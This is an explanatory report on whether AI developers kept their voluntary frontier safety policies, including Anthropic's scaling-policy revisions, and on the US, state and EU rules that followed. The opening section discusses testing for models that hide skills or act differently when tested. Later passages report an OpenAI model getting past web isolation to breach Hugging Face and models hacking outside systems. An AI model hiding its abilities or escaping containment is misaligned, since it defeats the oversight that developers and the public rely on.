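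To rule out an ability, testers need evidence that they would have found it. For example, a separate team can secretly train some models to hide a skill, mix them with ordinary models, and see how many the testers catch. If the testers catch 19 out of 20 of the models hiding a skill, then finding nothing in a new model is some evidence that it lacks the skill, though it might hide its abilities in a way that nobody thought to train. For alignment, the most useful comparison is between a model's behavior in tests and in real use, on tasks similar enough that any difference stands out. Developers hold most of the records needed for this comparison.

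## Do companies keep the standards they write for themselves?

Testing a model protects people only if the developer acts on the results. In 2023, nearly all the written promises to act were voluntary, so the main evidence on whether companies keep them comes from comparing what companies wrote with what they later did. Outsiders have tried to make this comparison several times, but the companies decide how much information to share with them.

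### Promises made to governments

In July 2023, seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have both employees and outside testers attack their models to find dangers, to protect model weights from theft, to share information about risks, and to report on what their models could do.

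*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. A company might guard its weights well but not disclose how, since the details could help a thief. Some of the signatories also hardly develop models.

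The scoring was generous in other places. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, often because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse.

The scores therefore measure disclosure better than conduct, and they cannot show whether the commitments changed what a company did. Wang and colleagues blamed the design of the commitments, because the White House had created no way to monitor them. They suggested requiring companies to report after six months on what they had done about each promise.

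Before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government asked for something closer to a safety standard. It invited leading developers to publish their policies in nine areas, including one it called responsible capability scaling. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all did so. The government asked only for publication, so a company could comply by describing what it already did.

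### How far company frameworks spread

OpenAI published its draft Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Like Anthropic's policy, both link dangerous abilities to safeguards. OpenAI grades abilities as High or Critical, and Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels". Anthropic counts the adoption of both frameworks among the successes of its own policy.

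At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies joined later.

By late 2025, 12 of these 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which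 had not signed at Seoul, had none either.

Some of the companies that did publish standards said they might not keep them if competitors lacked similar ones. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

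Outside graders have found the frameworks vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria taken from AI and older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from missing commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

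Ten of the 12 companies scored at least half marks for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much danger is too much. Many hedged on important actions, such as pausing, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the evidence on each model, but the company's leaders can make a decision without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

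Stelling and colleagues, including Campos, worked at SaferAI, so it is not surprising that they held AI companies to the standards of nuclear plants. They scored the companies' promises and did not check whether the companies kept them. They concluded that the frameworks were more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

In July 2026, a panel of seven experts convened by the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. The institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence, so these grades are not fully independent of the earlier ones. The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

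### Anthropic's record before 2026

Anthropic led both sets of grades and has published more than most companies about its own failures, so its record is the easiest to examine. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests didn't use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for.

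Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models noticeably less safe, which is plausible for its 2024 models. But the missing margin is more serious than a three-day delay, because the plan for stopping a training run in time depended on that margin.

Anthropic dealt with these problems partly by changing the rules. Version 2.0 of the policy, issued that month, replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates and allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three. It also turned the policy's most precise threshold, a numerical one for autonomy, into a "checkpoint" that led to more testing. Anthropic had decided that the abilities this threshold measured did not need ASL-3 safeguards after all.

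In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before it built models that reached the level below. In May, the month it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It said the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting around a model's filters, and that a few employees who might steal the weights added little to that danger.

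Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and several of the reasons are good. It had called its autonomy tasks placeholders from the start, and nobody knew how to measure a sixfold margin. But most of the changes gave the company more freedom, and it made two of them shortly before the requirements would have applied.

### What version 3.0 changed

The next change was much larger. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming difficult to rule out. For a model that could, the policy required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed this threshold and kept only a higher one, at which AI would double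 the pace of AI progress.

Version 3.0 also removed the general promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a 2023 passage in which Anthropic wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if it could not keep up with the necessary safety measures.

| | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 and later |
|---|---|---|
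| Safeguards are not ready in time | "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | No general duty to pause; since version 3.1, Anthropic "would strongly consider" it |
| Rivals are less careful | Start with strict safeguards and loosen them only in an extreme emergency (1.0), or if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent safeguards (from 2.0) | Start with current safeguards and add stricter ones if rivals do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead |
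| Security against theft by states | Required at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Account of the overall risk | Reports on whether models had reached thresholds and whether safeguards were adequate | A risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, much like the deployment problem that drew Karnofsky to standards. If one company pauses development to build safeguards and the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

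Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic says the industry should be able to argue strongly that even a well-funded group could not misuse or steal it. Anthropic itself promises to apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request and to advise governments on how to detect such threats. Readers can now see the gap between the two standards, which the old policy hid by promising the stricter one.

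In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still commits to delaying development of "highly capable" models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its closest competitors can already make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. "Highly capable" means roughly that the models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

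A model that helps novices make biological weapons would therefore not trigger either duty. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections in place for such a model, but GovAI found it unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to do so. The first duty also ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which can happen when a rival catches up.

### The roadmap, the risk reports and outside review

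Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with two documents. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to find ways of breaking the company's own filters that work better than the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Another is to keep central records of all important AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and will grade itself on them, but it doesn't promise to stop anything if it misses one.

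By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching several unconventional security research projects and finishing an internal report on how long it should keep data. Neither is very strong evidence yet, because launching a project is much easier than making it succeed.

The risk reports describe how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are with its safeguards in place, including some models that only its staff use. They must also explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' models are just as dangerous, it has to compare itself with those rivals and describe what it did to seek regulation. If this argument played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Under the first policy the Trust only had a right to be consulted on changes, so it has gained a veto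 in this situation.

Anthropic must get outside review of a report only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They see the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their views within 30 days. Anthropic began trial reviews before it had to. In a separate yearly review, outsiders check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

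Suppose again that a model crosses a threshold halfway through training while the security work is several months behind. Anthropic had to stop training under the 2023 policy, but under version 3.0 it can continue unless one of the two situations above applies. It then has to describe the problem in a report that the public may read months later.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 as the latest. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may pause in situations that the policy does not cover. Version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological weapons. Version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated AI research, which version 3.1 had already changed. Under the latest wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI progress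 is steady overall, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Version 3.4 also requires that at least 200 employees see the complete risk reports, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance.

Some of these revisions weakened the policy, but the changes to the Trust's powers strengthened it. The research threshold matters most because it determines when the remaining duties to delay apply. Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define at a time when its models may be approaching it.

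### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had been pushing for it since February 2025. In a post on the day of its release, he took significant responsibility for the change and described what he thought company policies had achieved since he helped METR design them.

He wrote that the policies were originally meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about which risks were real. A voluntary pause was never a main aim, he wrote, because he had always expected the benefits to come mostly from later regulation and from the work companies did to avoid embarrassment. He thought the policies had some success in building agreement, and that governments had required companies to have a policy but not to adopt any particularly ambitious safeguard.

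The clearest gain was in preventing misuse. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic's models had become much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would have been without the policy. Researchers built better filters because the policy required them, but engineers also had to fit the filters into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and persuade partners who sold the models to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal backed by the company's leaders gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort.

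The policy had mixed effects on Anthropic's security. It led the company to hire and build more, and to limit how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes a very large file of weights harder to copy. But Karnofsky feared that this had drawn attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thought Anthropic would probably have met anyway.

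His main worry was the next level. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach it within two years, and he saw no way to protect the weights from the best state-backed thieves by then without pausing, perhaps for several years. Declaring that a model had reached that level would have forced Anthropic to stop under its own policy, at enormous cost and, he believed, with little benefit to anyone else. He felt great pressure to conclude that the models were not capable enough or that the safeguards were on track, but he did not think the company had given in and made unreasonable judgements.

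This is a serious criticism of any policy that lets a company judge its own test results. The more an honest result would hurt the company, the more tempted its staff are to look for a reason to report a different one, and the tests are uncertain enough to allow it. Karnofsky's solution was to reduce the harm, so that staff could admit to a high risk without shutting down the business. It would be just as reasonable to conclude that the staff should not make the decision.

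He argued that a target works best when people can reach it. A runner trying to beat a personal record will probably run faster than one trying to beat the world record. This is a good reason to have a roadmap, but it means the goals depend on what the company can manage, whereas the original policy tried to work out what safety required.

### How critics and GovAI judged the change

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and Karnofsky acknowledged that the company was responsible for giving a stronger impression. Habryka replied that this understated what had happened. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. They had also told him to hold Anthropic to it, and he said none of them had described it as a commitment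 that applied only if other companies made the same one.

A defender answered that the old policy had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that whether those conditions could change was a separate matter. Habryka disagreed, arguing that if the leaders could rewrite the conditions whenever they disliked the result, the real condition was whether they still thought pausing was a good idea. Other critics said that people had chosen jobs because they trusted the promise. Karnofsky thought this was probably partly true, but he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom.

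In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz treated the change as a matter of trust and pointed out that Karnofsky had not been at Anthropic when the company made its commitments. Another critic pointed out that Karnofsky and his wife stood to gain a great deal if the company went public. These points don't show that his argument is wrong, but they are reasons to want someone else to make the decision.

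The record partly supports both sides. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, so readers had good reason to think the promise was close to unconditional. But from October 2024, a footnote in the policy contained a broader clause about less careful rivals. Anyone who relied on the promise after that could have known it was conditional, and the employees who described it as binding could have mentioned the footnote.

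GovAI's two reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked the new version at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three choices if it could not build the safeguards in time: pause and fall behind, use its escape clause and be tempted to understate the risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in use.

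Williams and Freund also had serious concerns. They thought that without the old promise, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting to high risk would cause much less alarm than a pause. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. If the real obstacle was collective action, then by its own reasoning Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. Anthropic would also still set its own goals and judge its own progress. Williams and Freund suggested small additions, such as a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's safety work.

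### Would rivals slow down too?

Much of this dispute depends on what the other developers want. Suppose there are two developers, A and B, and each can slow down or race. The numbers below are made up, and higher numbers are better for that developer.

| What happens | Value to A | Value to B, if B fears the race | Value to B, if B is happy to race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 | 1 |
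| A slows down, B races | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A races, B slows down | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If B fears the race, the two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one company does, the other does better by racing, so both race and get 1, though both would prefer to slow down together and get 3. A should therefore offer to slow down if B does, and B should accept if each can check on the other. Barnes had this situation in mind in 2023 when she argued that specific, tested promises would reduce the pressure to rush.

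The same offer fails if B prefers a race, which gives it 2, to a joint slowdown, which gives it 1. B may think the danger is slight, or it may be behind and want to catch up. If A slows down alone, B gets its best result and A gets its worst.

Karnofsky strongly denied that today's companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He believed that at least some developers not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, though he did not name them. A few months later, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had all said they would support a slowdown or pause if their main competitors, including Chinese ones, agreed to the same terms and everyone could verify compliance. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would be expected to say this, but it is also easy to say when nobody expects the conditions to be met, and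 none of the three had defined what would start or end a pause. Even if all three were sincere, Karnofsky could still be right if one capable rival preferred to race.

The table leaves out any effect that A's decision has on governments or on B's opinion of the danger. GovAI thought a pause by Anthropic could have been a convincing warning. Karnofsky expected most people to see it as a false alarm while the evidence of danger was still unclear, as it was for biological weapons. A government can also change the numbers in the table directly. In this example, a penalty of more than 3 for racing would make B slow down whatever it thought of the danger.

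### The delay of November 2026

Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. But on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

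On the trend METR measured that month, the length of task that leading models can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks, so a company that delays for that long could lose its lead. The effect on the world is probably much smaller. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Other companies kept training, and Anthropic continued its own smaller-scale research.

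The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will give up a commercial advantage for safety, which many of its critics had doubted. It is weaker evidence that the company keeps its written standards. Amodei said Anthropic had recently decided to require better alignment and security for the next generation of models, but he did not present the delay as required by the published policy. Anthropic's leaders thought the delay was a good idea, and Habryka said this condition was what had always mattered.

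### What would count as evidence

A voluntary standard holds if a company makes a sacrifice because the standard requires it, when its leaders would rather not. Three of Anthropic's decisions come close to meeting this test, each in a different way.

| Decision | Did a written rule require it? | Cost to the company | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Yes, once Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low | Large effort, but no pause; Anthropic called the cost reasonable | A public report on the safeguards, and whether the filters resist attack |
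| Keeping Mythos from the general public, spring 2026 | No; the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks | Sales to ordinary customers | Whether the public could use it |
| Delaying training, November 2026 | Apparently not | At least six weeks | Very little, since only Anthropic knew when training was due to begin |

The ASL-3 decision is the best of the three examples and a real success for the 2023 approach. Anthropic had written the rule in advance, followed it under uncertainty and built protections that Karnofsky thinks it would otherwise lack. But it had also narrowed the security requirement that same month, and it could meet the rest without stopping. None of the three examples shows a company halting a model because its own published policy required it to.

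A convincing case of a company keeping its standards would start with a threshold it had published well before building the model. The model would cross that threshold before the safeguards were ready, and the company would hold the model back while a competitor released something similar. Outsiders would need to see the test results and the planned release date. A smaller test could come sooner if an outside reviewer publicly disagreed with one of Anthropic's risk reports and Anthropic changed its plans as a result.

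The company would also have to keep the rule unchanged in the meantime, but Anthropic can currently publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect. It could promise that any change that weakens a commitment will take effect only after, say, six months, while changes that strengthen one apply at once. Karnofsky is right that companies need to be able to correct bad rules, and they still could, as long as they did it before they knew which model the old rule was about to block.

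## Did voluntary standards lead to binding rules?

A law can stop a company from rewriting its safety policy just before the policy would hold back a model. Most people who supported company standards in 2023 wanted such a law eventually. They disagreed with their critics about whether voluntary standards would help get one passed.

Supporters such as Barnes, Christiano and Amodei expected governments to make company standards a legal minimum and later raise it. Critics such as Leahy and Gabe expected the standards to reassure officials and so take the place of law.

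Both sides would have expected any law that passed to borrow from company policies, so a company's wording in a statute is weak evidence about who was right. Other evidence distinguishes the two predictions better. If company standards became the minimum for later laws, those laws should cover developers that never wrote a policy, require things the leading companies were not already doing, and become stricter over time. If the standards replaced law, officials should cite the companies' promises when they refuse to legislate, and companies should make new promises when pressure for law is strongest. Between 2023 and 2026, governments did some things that fit each prediction.

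### Biden's order and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 six weeks after Anthropic adopted its first policy. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. This requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues had suggested in July, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

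The October 2023 executive order dealt with some of the same subjects as the promises that seven companies had made at the White House three months earlier. It made some of those measures compulsory, including for companies that had promised nothing. It also told NIST to write guidelines for the tests. A developer whose model did badly had to report the result, but the order did not require any particular safeguard or prevent the developer from releasing the model.

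Supporters of a floor had predicted roughly this outcome, but it lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Karnofsky had worried that a new president might cancel a pause imposed by executive order, and Trump cancelled a much milder measure. The companies' own voluntary policies stayed in place after the revocation.

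Some government testing also depended on agreements with companies. NIST had arranged with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not include every frontier company.

### The 2026 order and an unpublished framework

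Trump signed an order of his own on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
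2. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences before it spreads further.

Like a company's if-then commitment, the order ties an action to a measured ability. But the action is only to give the government a look at the model, and the order doesn't specify any protections a covered model must have. The test also covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the process unless it was also good at hacking.

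The order is entirely voluntary for developers and states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the White House scrapped that draft in May after weeks of internal conflict.

By July, officials were negotiating with companies over benchmarks, timelines, and who would get access to new models in the United States and abroad, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose its metrics or start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Semafor reported that Anthropic,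 OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details shortly before officials briefed them. They and the other companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement anyway, according to Fortune (2026).

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) described it in *The Many Open Questions* as a de facto licensing system. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered. It is a poor safety standard in the 2023 sense of the term, because nobody without access to the document can check whether a developer has met it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objected that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges models against it, and that the order has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

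"De facto licensing" is probably too strong a term for a process that developers can decline, but declining may carry risks. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form and described it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The Congressional Research Service notes that by July the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. This gives companies a reason to cooperate even without a legal duty.

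The suspension is also the clearest case of the US government halting a frontier model, and it was not based on a published safety standard. In 2023, advocates of standards wanted developers to know in advance which test results would require them to stop and what they would have to do to continue.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of six companies signed a two-page statement on AI safety. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The White House later listed xAI under its owner, SpaceX. Trump published the statement under its official name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Some news reports called it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" instead.

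The accord asks each company for four layers of control. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its terms:

- The company sets up controls "to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment". These cover cyberattacks, biology and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
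- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- The company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

All four layers concern whether a company's controls work as it intended. The accord does not define what level of ability is too dangerous or name any safeguard that every company must have. It resembles ISO/IEC 42001, under which a company can keep its certificate after its managers accept a large risk. Wheeler (2026) similarly criticized the accord in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* for leaving companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

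It is also unclear how much the accord added, because the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Those practices had not always worked. In August, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web before breaching Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal safety team like the one in the accord's second layer depends on executives acting on its findings.

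The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on five. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company would form its safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it would have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check have to exist, and they have no deadline for finishing.

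This episode fits the critics' prediction better than anything else at the federal level. Several companies had reported models breaking into outside systems, and some of their leaders were calling for a slower pace. Trump, who opposed new legislation, then praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding". Duball found no enforcement mechanism and described the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu wrote that the accord formalised self-regulation as Washington's response to the safety failures (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

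Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Amodei both called the accord a start, whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks celebrated the companies for "accepting responsibility". The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A binding order followed the 2023 White House promises after about three months, but two months after the 2026 accord, the government had obtained only a set of voluntary deadlines.

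### California, New York and Illinois

State legislators went further than Congress, though their first major attempt failed. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

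A year later, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic abilities, which protections they apply, how they secure their model weights, how they use outside assessors, and who inside the company is responsible.

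That list closely follows METR's 2023 outline and the policies that companies wrote afterwards. A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, which the leading companies were already doing in some form. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would require what Anthropic and some of its rivals already did.

Other duties were new. The developer must follow the framework it has published, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models that only its own staff use. Employees who report serious dangers gain legal protection.

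Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and gives the state ways to verify what they report. The hope is that this will produce the evidence lawmakers need for later rules. SB 53 is close to the kind of law Karnofsky suggested in December 2024.

The drawback is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. A developer that commits to 100 hours of expert attacks on each model but does only 80 has broken its framework and may face a fine. One that commits to "appropriate testing" and does only 20 hours has probably complied.

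A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its general promise to pause, which the company did less than two months after the law took effect. In any case, Anthropic had published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its responsible scaling policy as a voluntary document. The law requires a company to keep the promises in its compliance framework, so the company can leave more ambitious promises out of that document.

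A class action over the Hugging Face breach accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law. Duball reports that the plaintiffs also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot avoid responsibility by saying the model acted on its own. If the court accepts this argument, SB 53 could affect liability for what models do, in addition to requiring published frameworks.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers must publish frameworks, as they do in California. New York's deadline for reporting critical incidents is stricter than California's, at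 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Large developers must also register with the state.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, has a framework requirement like the other two laws and takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it also requires large developers to have yearly independent audits, which no other state requires, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Anthropic had already arranged for outsiders to check each year whether it followed its main procedures, but few companies had promised anything similar, and none was legally required to do it. How independent the auditors will be depends on who chooses and pays them.

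The three laws bear out part of the supporters' prediction. They apply to large developers, including those that never signed a voluntary commitment. Each later law added to California's, but only on reporting and checking. Both attempts to make states block a dangerous release failed, one by veto and the other by amendment.

### Europe's law and its code of practice

While negotiating the AI Act, European legislators had to decide whether company promises were enough. In November 2023, Reuters reported that France, Germany and Italy had agreed to oppose binding rules for the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first. Critics had warned that voluntary commitments could replace binding rules in this way. But the agreement that negotiators reached on 8 December included binding duties for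 the developers of these models.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattacks. These duties took effect in August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

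Article 55 does not define how much testing or security is adequate. Harmonised standards could eventually do this, but in the meantime developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about 1,000 participants, and it was published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a developer signs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show that it complies in some other way.

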